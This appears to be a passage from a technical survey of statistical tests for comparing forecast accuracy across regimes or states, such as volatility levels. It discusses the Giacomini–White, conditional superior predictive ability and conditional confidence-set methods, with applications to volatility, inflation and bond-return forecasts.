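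These rejections indicate that the loss differential was unusual, but not necessarily that the forecasts differed in expected accuracy. A crisis that makes both forecasts' errors larger can produce an extreme differential even if neither forecast is more accurate in expectation. This is a serious limitation for volatility regimes, where a change in spread is almost certain.

Two tests from 2026 are designed to detect short runs of better performance. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) modifies the fluctuation test so that the window becomes a vanishing share of the sample as the sample grows, which gives the critical values a simple formula. In such short windows, estimation error also has a negligible effect on the comparison, so an evaluator can test West's null without knowing how the forecasters estimated their models. A further version scales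 each window by its local variance so that volatility alone does not produce large statistics. In the paper's application, professional forecasts beat simple statistical ones mainly in recessions, which were typically short, and were comparable at other times.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, let the length of the episode vary. Their "scan" test computes a statistic for every interval between a minimum and a maximum length, at every forecast horizon, and takes the largest. With 60 months of forecasts, intervals of six to 12 months and 24 horizons, it would compute 8,736 statistics. A simulation with random multipliers, similar to the one in the threshold test, accounts for this search.

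The scan test's null hypothesis is that B is never better than A in expectation, so a rejection indicates that B had the temporary advantage. Chen and colleagues applied the test to UK inflation, where B used tens of thousands of individual price quotes a month. B was worse than a benchmark based on past inflation at every horizon before 2020 and better at nearly every horizon afterwards. The scan test detected periods in which B did better, but it does not identify the economic condition behind them. The researchers interpret the pattern as an effect of large shocks.

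### Choosing a test

The choice depends on what the researcher knows before looking at the losses:

| What the researcher knows | Suitable test | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| The regime variable and its threshold | Giacomini–White with h = (1, S) | Expected losses differ in at least one regime |
| The variable but not the threshold | Threshold test | Expected losses differ in at least one state, with an estimated boundary |
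| Only that two regimes recur | Markov-switching test | At least one unobserved regime has a nonzero mean differential |
| Only that accuracy may change for long periods | Fluctuation test | Expected losses differed at some time |
| Only that one forecast may lead briefly | Short-window or scan test | Expected losses differed during some short interval |
| The dates of one brief event | Andrews's test | The loss differential was unusual during the event |

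A researcher with a credible threshold should use it, because less prior knowledge usually means a wider search and therefore less power. The tests lower in the table can still suggest a regime variable, for instance if the episodes they detect coincide with tight credit, but researchers would then have to test that variable on new data.

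## Does one forecast win in every state?

A forecaster who must use one method every day wants it to be at least as accurate as its rivals at every level of volatility. The Giacomini–White test cannot check this, because its null hypothesis is that the forecasts are equally accurate, and a rejection does not show which forecast is better in which state. Li and colleagues therefore developed the one-sided conditional superior predictive ability test.

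The researcher names one method as the benchmark and chooses a state variable X, such as the previous day's VIX. If Y is a rival's loss minus the benchmark's loss, the null hypothesis is

E[Y ∣ X = x] ≥ 0 for every value x and every rival.

Y equals the loss differential d used so far if B is the benchmark and A is the rival, but it equals −d if the roles are reversed.

The new null completes a set of four:

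| | Expected losses are equal | Benchmark is at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Diebold–Mariano | Hansen's superior predictive ability test |
| In every state | Giacomini–White | Li and colleagues |

Peter Hansen's 2005 test refined earlier work by Halbert White. A benchmark that is at least as good in every state is also at least as good on average, so the conditional null is stricter than the unconditional one.

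### From a curve to a verdict

The regime tests described earlier compare two or more averages. Here the expected loss difference is a curve over the state variable, and the test has to judge the whole curve at once:

1. Regress Y on a polynomial in x. The fitted values trace the estimated curve ĥ(x). Li and colleagues use up to five polynomial terms and let an information criterion choose the number.
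2. Estimate the covariance matrix of the coefficients with a HAC estimator, and from it the standard error s(x) of the curve at each x.
3. Draw random coefficient errors with that covariance matrix many times. Each draw gives a curve of pure noise, measured in standard errors.
4. Set aside the states and rivals for which the benchmark is clearly ahead, since they cannot be where the null fails. Record the maximum of each noise curve over what remains. The 95th percentile of these maxima is k.
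5. Compute the upper bound ĥ(x) + k·s(x). Reject the null at the 5% level if the bound is below zero anywhere.

With several rivals, the test uses the lowest of their bounds. The range of x where a bound is negative also shows where that rival beats the benchmark.

The theory requires a continuous state variable, but the running example illustrates the arithmetic. With A as the benchmark, the mean of Y is −0.40 in high volatility, with a standard error of 0.10, and +0.10 in calm markets, with a standard error of 0.05. For two independent states k is 1.95, so the bound in high volatility is −0.40 + 0.195, or about −0.20, and the test rejects A. With B as the benchmark, the calm mean is −0.10 and the bound is −0.10 + 0.098 = −0.002, so the test also narrowly rejects B, and neither forecast is best in both regimes.

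Step 4 does not change that calculation. It would discard the high-volatility state only if B's lead there exceeded about 0.50, in which case k would fall to 1.64, the usual one-sided critical value.

A curve needs a larger k than two points do. With one rival, a five-term polynomial and no states set aside, k is about 2.6 if the state variable is evenly distributed and the noise is uncorrelated with constant variance. Under the same conditions, the curve's standard error is five times that of the overall mean at either end and 1.9 times in the middle. With 3,000 forecasts, a rival therefore needs an estimated lead of about 0.23 standard deviations at the end of the range, but only 0.09 in the middle. The estimate at either end is only as precise as an average over 120 days. This matters for volatility because the most turbulent markets are at the end of the range.

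The number of polynomial terms has to grow with the sample for the polynomial to match an arbitrary curve, but standard central limit theorems cover only a fixed number of averages. Li and colleagues prove a new approximation result that, in a simple case, lets the number of terms grow almost as fast as the cube root of the sample size. An earlier result by Li and Liao required the number of terms to grow more slowly than the fifth root.

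### A benchmark that wins on average and loses in places

Li and colleagues compared their test with Hansen's on simulated loss differences of the form

Y = 1 − a·exp(−(x − c)²) + noise.

The state x follows an autoregression with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 3. When a = 1, the two forecasts have equal expected loss at x = c and the benchmark is better everywhere else, so the conditional null only just holds. When a is larger, the rival is better near c. With a = 1.5 and c = 0, the rival has the lower expected loss when x is between −0.64 and 0.64, which is 48% of the time, and the difference is as large as 0.5. Averaged over all states, the benchmark's expected loss is still lower by 0.13. The rival has the lower average loss only when a exceeds 1.73 if c = 0, or 2.42 if c = 1.

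With 500 forecasts, Hansen's test almost never rejected below those thresholds, as it should, while the conditional test's rejection rate was already rising towards 100%. Above them, both nulls are false, but the conditional test still rejected more often because the rival's lead is much larger near c than on average.

The test's power falls sharply when the noise is serially correlated. In a version with three rivals and a = 1.5, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 92% to 98% of samples when the noise was uncorrelated, but in 40% to 47% when neighbouring noise values had a correlation of 0.8.

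When the null was true, the test rejected in 0.3% to 4.8% of samples at a nominal 5% level. It is conservative because the researcher does not know that the curve touches zero at only one point and has to allow for a wider region. These rejection rates were obtained with a HAC estimator that first filters out most of the serial correlation. With a plain Newey–West estimator, the rate reached 8.4% in samples of 250.

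*Conditional evaluation of predictive models* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2022) describes the test's Stata command, which uses a Newey–West estimator with zero lags by default. That setting is suitable for independent observations, so anyone with serially correlated losses has to change it.

### Volatility forecasts across VIX levels

The main application compares six forecasts of the next day's realised variance for the S&P 500 and 27 stocks from the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The data run from April 1997 to December 2013, and rolling windows of 1,000 days leave more than 3,000 forecasts for each asset. The state variable is the previous day's VIX.

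Three of the models are autoregressions. AR(1) uses only yesterday's realised variance, AR(22) uses the last 22 days, and a third version uses LASSO, a method that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, to select among those 22 lags. ARFIMA is a fractionally integrated model, in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly. The HAR model, a standard in this field, forecasts

φ₀ + φ₁·(yesterday) + φ₂·(5-day average) + φ₃·(22-day average).

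HARQ replaces φ₁, the weight on yesterday's realised variance, with φ₁ + φ_Q·√RQ, where RQ, the realised quarticity, measures how noisy that variance estimate is. The model can thus give the estimate less weight when it is unreliable, as it often is in a crisis.

Li and colleagues call their loss function QLIKE, but it inverts the ratio in the first section's formula. They divide the forecast by the realised variance, so a forecast of twice the outcome scores 0.31 and one of half the outcome scores 0.19. Their Stata article calls the same formula Stein's loss. The best forecast under this loss is below the conditional mean, by 22% if the logarithm of realised variance has a standard deviation of 0.5 given past information. Unlike the usual QLIKE, this loss is not robust to a noisy proxy. The study's rankings therefore favour low forecasts and might change under the usual version.

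HARQ had the lowest average loss, at 0.185. The table shows how many of the 28 assets had a rejection at the 5% level when HARQ was the benchmark. The first two counts come from the February 2020 draft, and the last comes from the 2022 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*. *Replicating Li et al. (2022)* reproduces the table from that article.

| Rival | Rival's average loss | Rejections on average loss, draft | Rejections across VIX states, draft | Rejections across VIX states, published |
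|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARFIMA | 0.198 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| HAR | 0.213 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| AR(22) | 0.229 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AR(22) with LASSO | 0.298 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| AR(1) | 0.401 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The draft's most striking result was that the number of rejections against ARFIMA rose from 2 to 13, which suggested that HARQ's lead often disappeared at some VIX levels. In the published table, the number is 2. Chance alone could easily produce two rejections, as with the 28 tail-risk tests described earlier, so the published figures give little reason to think that ARFIMA beats HARQ at any VIX level.

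The five rejections against AR(1) are harder to dismiss as chance. If the assets were independent, five or more false rejections would occur about 1% of the time, and even less often because the test is conservative. But stock volatilities rise and fall together, so one unusual episode could produce several rejections at once. Li and colleagues do not interpret the counts jointly.

The conditional null is stricter, so it can be false in more ways, and we should expect more rejections. A larger count across VIX states is therefore not in itself evidence of a better test. The count can also fall, because a test of a whole curve has less power when one forecast leads by the same amount in every state. For example, with AR(22) as the benchmark and HAR as the rival, the draft reports 26 rejections on average loss and 23 across VIX states.

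HARQ's advantage over HAR is much clearer. The published test rejected the null for all 28 assets when HAR was the benchmark and HARQ the rival, and for 21 when ARFIMA was the benchmark.

In the draft's results for Johnson & Johnson, AR(1) did worse than HAR when the VIX was below 30 and appeared to do better above it. The test did not reject HAR, but the result was close, with a p-value of 0.07 in the later reproduction. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a short memory adapts faster in extreme turbulence. This is plausible, but days with a VIX above 30 are rare, and the curve is least precise there. HARQ had a lower estimated loss than HAR at every VIX level, and the difference was significant for VIX values between about 11 and 24.

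AR(1)'s apparent strength in a crisis does not extend to every stock. In the Stata article's example, which uses 3,180 forecasts for Boeing, HAR had the lower estimated loss over the entire VIX range. The test rejected AR(1) as a benchmark (p = 0.0002) but did not reject HAR.

A researcher with no natural benchmark can use each method as the benchmark in turn and keep those that the test does not reject. The methods kept form a confidence set for the most superior method. If some method is at least as good as all the others in every state, the set contains it with probability at least 95% in large samples. The set can be empty, as in the running example, where the test rejects both A and B. In the published volatility study, HARQ was in the set for 24 of the 28 assets. For the S&P 500, *Replicating Li et al. (2022)* finds that the 90% set contains only HARQ.

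That reproduction uses *forecastdom*, an R package by Cabrera (2026) that offers the test alongside Hansen's and Giacomini and White's. Of the 30 pairwise counts, 23 match the published ones exactly and the rest differ by one or two, which the article attributes to random simulation draws. In one borderline case, Johnson & Johnson, the draft found that no rival significantly improved on HARQ, but the reproduction rejects HARQ with a p-value of about 0.01 because rivals do slightly better when the VIX is between 25 and 40. The output shows a p-value of 1 for some benchmarks that the test decisively rejects, so the sign of the lowest bound is a safer guide than the printed p-value.

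HARQ's record also covers only five rivals and data that end in 2013. *Realized Volatility Forecasting* (Shi, Yu and Zhang, 2025) compares more models, including continuous-time models from research on "rough" volatility, which moves more jaggedly than volatility in standard models. *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2025) evaluates large pre-trained forecasting models with the Diebold–Mariano and Giacomini–White tests, and separately splits its results into ten groups by the day's realised variance. Classifying each day by its own volatility is the look-ahead error described earlier. Grouping days by the previous day's VIX would avoid it.

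### Inflation forecasts that tie on average

The second application in the draft uses eight methods to forecast US consumer price inflation one month ahead, over the 312 months from 1990 to 2015. Four are traditional: a random walk, a first-order autoregression, a factor model and a Bayesian vector autoregression. The other four use machine learning. LASSO and the elastic net shrink the coefficients of a regression with many predictors. Bagging averages forecasts from many resampled versions of the data. The last method runs a linear regression on variables chosen by a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees.

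Li and colleagues tested each method as the benchmark against the seven others, first on average squared error and then across the states of seven variables, including recent inflation, unemployment, the VIX and an index of macroeconomic uncertainty. That makes 49 conditional tests for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Mean squared error relative to the random walk | Rejections on average loss, out of 7 | Rejections across states, out of 49 |
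|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with regression | 0.65 | 0 | 2 |
| Elastic net | 0.69 | 0 | 3 |
| LASSO | 0.69 | 0 | 4 |
| Bagging | 0.69 | 0 | 17 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.74 | 1 | 7 |
| Factor model | 0.76 | 3 | 25 |
| First-order autoregression | 0.81 | 3 | 22 |
| Random walk | 1.00 | 7 | 48 |

The four machine-learning methods are indistinguishable on average loss, but bagging differs from the other three across states. It had 17 rejections in 49 tests, far more than the 2.5 false rejections that would be expected at most at the 5% level. The totals for the other three could be due to chance. Five of bagging's rejections came from tests using the uncertainty index, each against a different rival.

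The estimated curves show that methods with equal average performance can differ at particular levels of uncertainty. Compared with the random-forest method, the elastic net and LASSO did worse when uncertainty was low and better when it was high. Bagging did worse at every level of uncertainty, and most of its shortfall came from the most uncertain months. Li and colleagues see this as support for the concern that some machine-learning methods fit normal times too closely and fail in conditions absent from their training data.

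However, severe uncertainty was rare in those 312 months. By the earlier calculation, the estimate at the end of a five-term curve is about as precise as an average of 12 months, so bagging's failure may reflect a single crisis. When Li and colleagues tested the random-forest method against all seven rivals jointly, they also rejected it for three of the seven state variables: recent inflation, industrial production and macroeconomic uncertainty.

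### A separate set for each state

If every method loses in some state, a search for one that never loses will find none. Bauer and Kazak therefore ask which methods are best in each state. Their conditional method confidence set applies an existing procedure, the model confidence set of Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason, to each state separately.

The states must be discrete, such as crisis and non-crisis, and known when the forecasts are made. For one state, the procedure is as follows:

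1. Take only the losses of forecasts made in that state.
2. For each method, compute its average loss minus the average over all methods still in the set, and divide by the standard error.
3. Compare the largest of these ratios with a critical value from a bootstrap, which resamples blocks of consecutive losses to preserve their correlation.
4. If the ratio is above the critical value, remove that method and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

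In large samples, the chance of removing any of a state's best methods is at most about 5%. This guarantee applies to each state separately, so with five independent states, the chance of at least one such mistake could reach 23%.

With two methods, the procedure amounts to a t-test in each state. In the running example, the set contains only B in high volatility and only A in calm markets. The theory assumes that the ranking within a state never reverses over time. That assumption would fail if B led in one crisis and A in the next, because "crisis" would then be too broad a state.

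Bauer and Kazak compare their approach with a common shortcut: running the Wald test once and, if it rejects, choosing the method with the lower average loss in each state. A large difference in one state can cause the rejection, so the shortcut may also choose a method in the other state, where there is hardly any evidence. They simulated samples of 500 forecasts with two equally likely states, in which one method led by 0.6 in the first state and the other led by 0.03 in the second. The Wald test rejected in 99% of samples, and the shortcut chose the worse method for the second state in 40% of all samples. A separate t-test in that state rejected equality in only 6%. Testing each regime's contribution after the joint test, as in the procedure for one-step forecasts described earlier, also prevents this error.

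Neither the Wald test nor separate t-tests for each state always have more power. When the forecasting methods differed by 0.6 in a state that occurred 20% of the time and did not differ otherwise, the t-test for the rare state rejected in 85% of samples and the Wald test in 74%. But when two equally likely states had opposite differences of 0.3, the Wald test rejected in 86% and each t-test in about 66%, because the Wald test combines the evidence from both states. In the simulation that resembles the running example, the Wald test rejected in 50% of samples, about as often as the t-test for the rare state.

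Bauer and Kazak apply their method to expected shortfall, which regulators require banks to forecast under stress. They considered 30 large stocks and 20 forecasting methods, counting the same model with a two-year and a four-year estimation window as two methods. They defined five stress states, each from a different group of risk factors, such as exchange rates, the VIX or commodity prices. Each state consists of the 252 days on which its risk factor was most severe. For each stock and state, they averaged the forecasts of the methods that remained in the set, and tracked these averages from 2015 to 2019.

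The surviving methods varied with the stock, the stress state, the forecast horizon and the estimation window. No model based on extreme value theory, which concentrates on the tails of the distribution, survived for any stock or state, and methods that rely on historical simulation survived less often than most. For ten-day forecasts, one GARCH-type model with fat-tailed shocks often survived with a 500-day window but rarely with a 1,000-day window. The set of surviving methods based on all days was smaller than the sets for stress states and differed sharply from them.

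A combination based on a multi-forecast version of the Wald test kept more of the conservative models and predicted larger losses. Bauer and Kazak conclude that this test lacks power in short stress periods and leads banks to hold too much capital. The comparison is not entirely fair to the Wald test, because they computed it using a HAC estimator with lags of up to a quarter of the sample, and its results changed substantially with a simple variance.

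Each stress state is a one-year period, so it provides roughly one episode of evidence, however many daily losses it contains. Researchers can also identify these states only afterwards. The bootstrap used only 100 draws, which makes the critical values imprecise. Bauer and Kazak compare the size and stability of the combined forecasts, not their losses from 2015 to 2019. A smaller forecast of expected shortfall reduces the capital a bank must hold, but it is an improvement only if it is more accurate.

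## Can the regime be used to choose the next forecast?

If high volatility signals that B will do better tomorrow, a forecaster can use A in calm markets and B in turbulent ones. Giacomini and White propose a two-step rule. The forecaster first runs the conditional test. If it rejects, the forecaster regresses the loss differential on the test function and combines the coefficients with the test function's latest value to predict the next differential. The forecaster then chooses B if the prediction is positive and A if it is negative.

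In the running example, the regression has an intercept of −0.10 and a slope of 0.50, so the predicted differential is −0.10 in calm markets and +0.40 in high volatility. The rule therefore uses A in calm markets and B in high volatility. This reduces the average loss by 0.08 per day compared with always using either forecast, because the loss is 0.40 lower than A's on one day in five and 0.10 lower than B's on the other four.

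Giacomini and White also allow a threshold other than zero, which suits a forecaster who finds it burdensome to change methods. The value of switching depends on how long regimes last. In the earlier Markov-switching example, turbulent spells last 20 days on average and calm ones 80. A forecaster following the rule switches about twice in 100 days and reduces loss by 8 units, so switching is worthwhile if the burden of each switch is equivalent to less than 4 units of loss. If the turbulent days were scattered at random, the forecaster would switch about 32 times in 100 days, and that limit would fall to 0.25 units.

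### How often the rule would have chosen each method

In their working paper, Giacomini and White applied the rule to eight monthly US series, four measuring real activity and four measuring prices. They compared five methods at horizons of one, six and 12 months, using rolling windows of about 150 months. Three use 145 predictors. Sequential selection keeps only the predictors that pass a series of significance tests, diffusion indexes compress them into a few common factors, and Bayesian shrinkage keeps them all but pulls their coefficients towards zero. The other two, an autoregression and a random walk, served as benchmarks.

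Giacomini and White conditioned on the latest loss differential. For each pair of methods, they report a p-value and the share of dates between 1972 and 1998 on which the rule would have chosen each method. For industrial production one month ahead, for instance, the test rejected equal accuracy under squared error with a p-value of 0.001, and the rule would have chosen Bayesian shrinkage over the autoregression on 93% of dates.

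Under squared error, the test favoured shrinkage over the autoregression at the 10% level in 11 of 12 comparisons across the four real series and three horizons. Sequential selection did worst, probably because it often kept 40 or more predictors. For prices, few methods improved on the autoregression.

In all 11 of those comparisons, the rule would have chosen shrinkage on at least 93% of dates, so a forecaster who picked the method with the lower average loss, without conditioning, would have done much the same. The choice varied more in comparisons with the random walk. For industrial production one month ahead under absolute error, the rule would have chosen the autoregression on 69% of dates and the random walk on the rest.

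The share of dates does not reflect the size of the differences. In the running example, the rule chooses B on only 20% of days, although the two forecasts are equally accurate on average. Granziera and Sekhposyan suggest weighting each date by the size of the predicted differential. A's predicted advantages sum to 40 over the 400 calm days and B's sum to 40 over the 100 turbulent days, so B's weighted share is 50%.

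Neither share measures how well the rule would have worked in practice. Giacomini and White estimated the coefficients from the whole period, so a forecaster in 1975 could not have known them.

### Why a rejection does not guarantee a gain

Evaluating the rule on the data used to estimate it makes the rule look better than it is. With a regime indicator, the rule chooses whichever forecast had the lower average loss in each regime, so in that sample it can never do worse than A or B alone. Suppose the two forecasts are equally accurate in both regimes, and the sample otherwise resembles the running example. In the 5% of samples where the test falsely rejects, the rule appears to reduce loss by an average of 0.054 per day compared with always using A, although the true reduction is zero. The apparent reduction is two-thirds of the genuine reduction in the running example.

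Estimation error also reduces real gains. If the true regime means are +0.40 and −0.10, a rule estimated from 500 days picks the wrong forecast for calm markets in about 2% of samples, and its expected reduction in loss on later days is 0.078 instead of 0.08. With 100 days, it picks the wrong forecast for calm markets in 19% of samples and for high volatility in 4%, and the expected reduction falls to 0.062.

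These figures assume that the forecaster applies the rule whether or not the test rejects. With 100 days, the test has about 41% power at the 5% level, so a forecaster who kept using A until the test rejected would expect to reduce loss by less than 0.034 per day. A significance test limits false claims, but a forecaster has to choose a method every day, and choosing the worse one adds little loss when the forecasts are nearly equal. The shortcut that Bauer and Kazak simulated often chose the worse method for one state, but this added only 0.03 to the loss on each day in that state.

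Conditioning can also add noise without benefit. If B leads by 0.05 in both regimes and the forecaster has 500 days of data, choosing separately for each regime raises expected loss by 0.009 per day compared with always using B, while choosing by the overall average raises it by 0.007.

Regimes also end, sometimes before the outcome arrives. Suppose B's lead depends on whether the outcome falls on a turbulent day, and regimes persist as in the Markov-switching example. If the forecaster last observed the regime k days before the outcome, the expected saving is

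0.08 × 0.9375ᵏ.

This is 0.075 for one day, 0.039 for 11 days and 0.022 for 20 days, so a volatility regime is much more useful for choosing tomorrow's forecast than next month's.

The relation between regimes and accuracy can also change. Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, compared forecasts of the S&P 500's variance from 2009 to 2013. The HAR model was consistently among the best methods in normal markets until the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. After that, HAR dropped out of the best set completely. A rule estimated on pre-crash data would have continued to favour it.

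### Switching or averaging

A forecaster can also combine A and B. If B's forecast b gets weight w and A's forecast a gets 1 − w, the squared error of the combination is

(1 − w) · (A's squared error) + w · (B's squared error) − w(1 − w)(a − b)².

The last term is the reduction in loss from combining the forecasts, and it grows with the gap between them. With equal weights, it is (a − b)²/4. A and B have the same average loss in the running example, so averaging them lowers the average daily loss by this amount compared with using either alone. Perfect switching lowers it by 0.08 regardless of the gap, so the equal-weighted average is better if the forecasts differ by more than about 0.57.

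The weights can also depend on the regime. If μ is the mean loss differential in a regime and the gap is constant, the best weight on B is

w = ½ + μ / (2(a − b)²),

limited to values between 0 and 1. With a gap of 1, B's weight is 0.70 in high volatility and 0.45 in calm markets. The table gives the saving per day for the running example, before estimation error:

| Gap between the forecasts | Switching by regime | Equal weights | Weights that depend on the regime |
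|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from knowing the regime when the forecasts are close together, and from averaging when they are far apart. Regime-dependent weights are never worse than the alternatives in this table, but a forecaster has to estimate them, unlike equal weights. An evaluation of a switching rule should therefore compare it with the plain average.

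### Switching on later data

A fair way to check the rule is to estimate it on one part of the record and apply it to later forecasts. Granziera and Sekhposyan did this with their 117 models of US industrial production and inflation, each of which adds one economic variable to a benchmark autoregression. Every month, they regressed the latest 120 loss differentials on a constant and one conditioning variable, such as an index of financial conditions, and used the predicted differential to choose between the model and the benchmark. The evaluation ran from 1979 to early 2016.

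They also tried a weighted average, in which the model's weight is the estimated probability that it will have the smaller squared error. This rule changes the weights only moderately. In the running example, if the differentials are normally distributed, B's weight is 0.66 in high volatility and 0.46 in calm markets.

The table shows how many models, on average across the conditioning variables, gave the switching rule a lower root mean squared error than the benchmark. It also shows the largest reductions in that error from the weighted average:

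| | Production, 1 month | Production, 12 months | Inflation, 1 month | Inflation, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models for which switching beat the benchmark, out of 117 | 59 | 66 | 29 | 40 |
| Largest gain from weighting, against the benchmark | 12% | 16% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Largest gain from weighting, against equal weights | 4% | 11% | 7% | 10.5% |

Switching improved on the benchmark for about half the industrial production models but only a quarter to a third of the inflation models. The largest gain from switching was 21%, but that is a poor guide to what a forecaster could expect, because nobody knew in advance which model and conditioning variable would produce it.

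Weighting did slightly better than switching one month ahead, but switching produced larger gains at 12 months. Removing the conditioning variable from the weights seldom improved the forecasts, which suggests that the variable added something beyond averaging. Past relative performance was the most reliable conditioning variable at 12 months. Granziera and Sekhposyan got slightly worse results when they allowed a switch away from the benchmark only if the coefficients were statistically significant.

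Granziera and Sekhposyan's exercise was not fully in real time. They used revised data because the original releases of most conditioning variables were unavailable or started too late. Forecasters at the time would have had less accurate data, so the gains may be overstated.

### Choosing among several forecasts

The number of pairwise tests grows quickly with the number of methods (six methods require 15), so Borup and Thyrsgaard extended the Giacomini–White test to compare all the methods at once. For methods 1, 2 and 3, the test uses the differential between 1 and 2 and the differential between 2 and 3. The differential between 1 and 3 is the sum of these two, so including it would add no information. The order of the methods does not affect the result.

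The rest of the calculation is the same as for two methods. With p + 1 methods and q elements in the test function, we average pq products, and the Wald statistic has a chi-squared limit with pq degrees of freedom. Six methods and h = (1, x) give 10 degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 18.3.

The covariance matrix grows even faster. With 20 methods and two elements in h, the researcher has to estimate 741 distinct variances and covariances, which can make the test unreliable in short samples. Borup and Thyrsgaard propose two finite-sample corrections, one of which uses a more stable estimate of this matrix.

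In *Predicting Bond Return Predictability*, Borup, Eriksen and colleagues (2024) used the test to forecast monthly returns on US Treasury bonds in excess of the return on a one-month Treasury bill. The benchmark forecasts a constant excess return, as the expectations hypothesis of interest rates implies. Five other methods each add one predictor or set of predictors, such as yield spreads or a macroeconomic factor. An earlier manuscript, *Predicting bond return predictability* (2020), gives detailed results.

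The researchers conditioned the test separately on the Purchasing Managers' Index (PMI), a business survey published on the first business day of each month, and on an index of macroeconomic uncertainty. For bonds with maturities of two to five years, the conditional test statistics from 1990 to 2018 were between 26 and 35, well above the critical value of 18.3. The unconditional test did not reject equal accuracy for any maturity.

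They then used the following procedure each month from 2000 to 2018:

1. Regress the loss differentials from the previous 120 months on a constant and the state variable, and rank the methods by predicted loss.
2. Run the multivariate test. If it rejects, remove the method with the highest predicted loss and test again.
3. When the test no longer rejects, average the remaining forecasts with equal weights.

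The procedure can therefore select a single method, average all six, or do anything in between. The next table shows the reduction in mean squared error, with one-sided p-values in brackets for the comparison with a plain average of all the methods:

| Bond maturity | Plain average against constant forecast | PMI rule against constant forecast | Uncertainty rule against constant forecast | PMI rule against plain average | Uncertainty rule against plain average |
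|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.1% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 2.0% (0.01) | 4.0% (0.02) |
| 3 years | 5.3% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 0.4% (0.24) | 1.6% (<0.01) |
| 4 years | 4.9% | 5.1% | 6.1% | 0.2% (0.33) | 1.3% (<0.01) |
| 5 years | 4.6% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 1.7% (0.06) | 0.4% (0.22) |

Most of the improvement came from averaging. Conditioning on the state variable added at most 4 percentage points, and its advantage over the plain average was significant at the 5% level in only four of eight comparisons. Those comparisons are also far from independent, because the returns on the four bonds have correlations of at least 0.93. A version of the rule that ranked methods by past average performance, without a state variable, did not significantly improve on the plain average for any maturity. The state variable therefore appears to have helped, but only modestly.

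The rule usually dropped the constant forecast when the economy was strong. It kept that forecast in 33% to 48% of the months when the PMI was in its top fifth, depending on the maturity, compared with 97% to 100% of the months when the PMI was in its bottom fifth. The other methods did tend to beat the constant forecast in strong months and lose to it in weak ones. Borup and colleagues report that the main findings are the same if the VXO replaces the uncertainty index.

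Borup and colleagues overstate their results when they claim that the combined forecasts do at least as well as the plain average in every state. For three-year bonds in months with a low PMI, the PMI rule reduced the mean squared error by 1.5% relative to the constant forecast, while the plain average reduced it by 2.5%. Unlike them, other researchers studying the same market have found that returns are more predictable in recessions. Borup and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to different forecasting methods, including models whose coefficients change over time. If they are right, a forecaster cannot apply their switching pattern to a different set of methods.

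They also estimated what the forecasts would be worth to a highly risk-averse investor who divides money between one of these bonds and a Treasury bill. Before trading costs, the PMI rule was worth 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points of return a year more than the constant forecast.

Borup and Thyrsgaard report that a similar conditional combination of volatility forecasts for the S&P 500 significantly improved on individual methods and on other combinations. However, their five years of data contain few separate episodes of turbulence.

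### Putting the regime inside the model

Switching can only choose among existing forecasts. If both A and B are poor in a crisis, a forecaster may do better by building the regime into a single model. *The Aligned Economic Index & The State Switching Model* (2025) takes this approach to monthly excess returns on the S&P 500, with the equation

Rₜ₊₁ = β₀ + δ₀Sₜ + β₁Sₜxₜ + γ₁(1 − Sₜ)xₜ + εₜ₊₁.

Here x is a predictor whose slope is β₁ when S = 1 and γ₁ when S = 0. If the slopes are equal and δ₀ is zero, the equation becomes an ordinary regression with no regimes.

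Granziera and Sekhposyan prefer to leave the original models unchanged. They argue that a rejection by the conditional test does not show how to change a model, and that a richer specification may fit chance patterns in the data. This risk is greatest in the rare regime. If S = 1 in one month out of five, a forecaster with 20 years of monthly data has only 48 observations for estimating β₁. Assuming x and the noise vary equally in both regimes, the sampling variance of that estimate is about five times that of a slope estimated from all 240 months.
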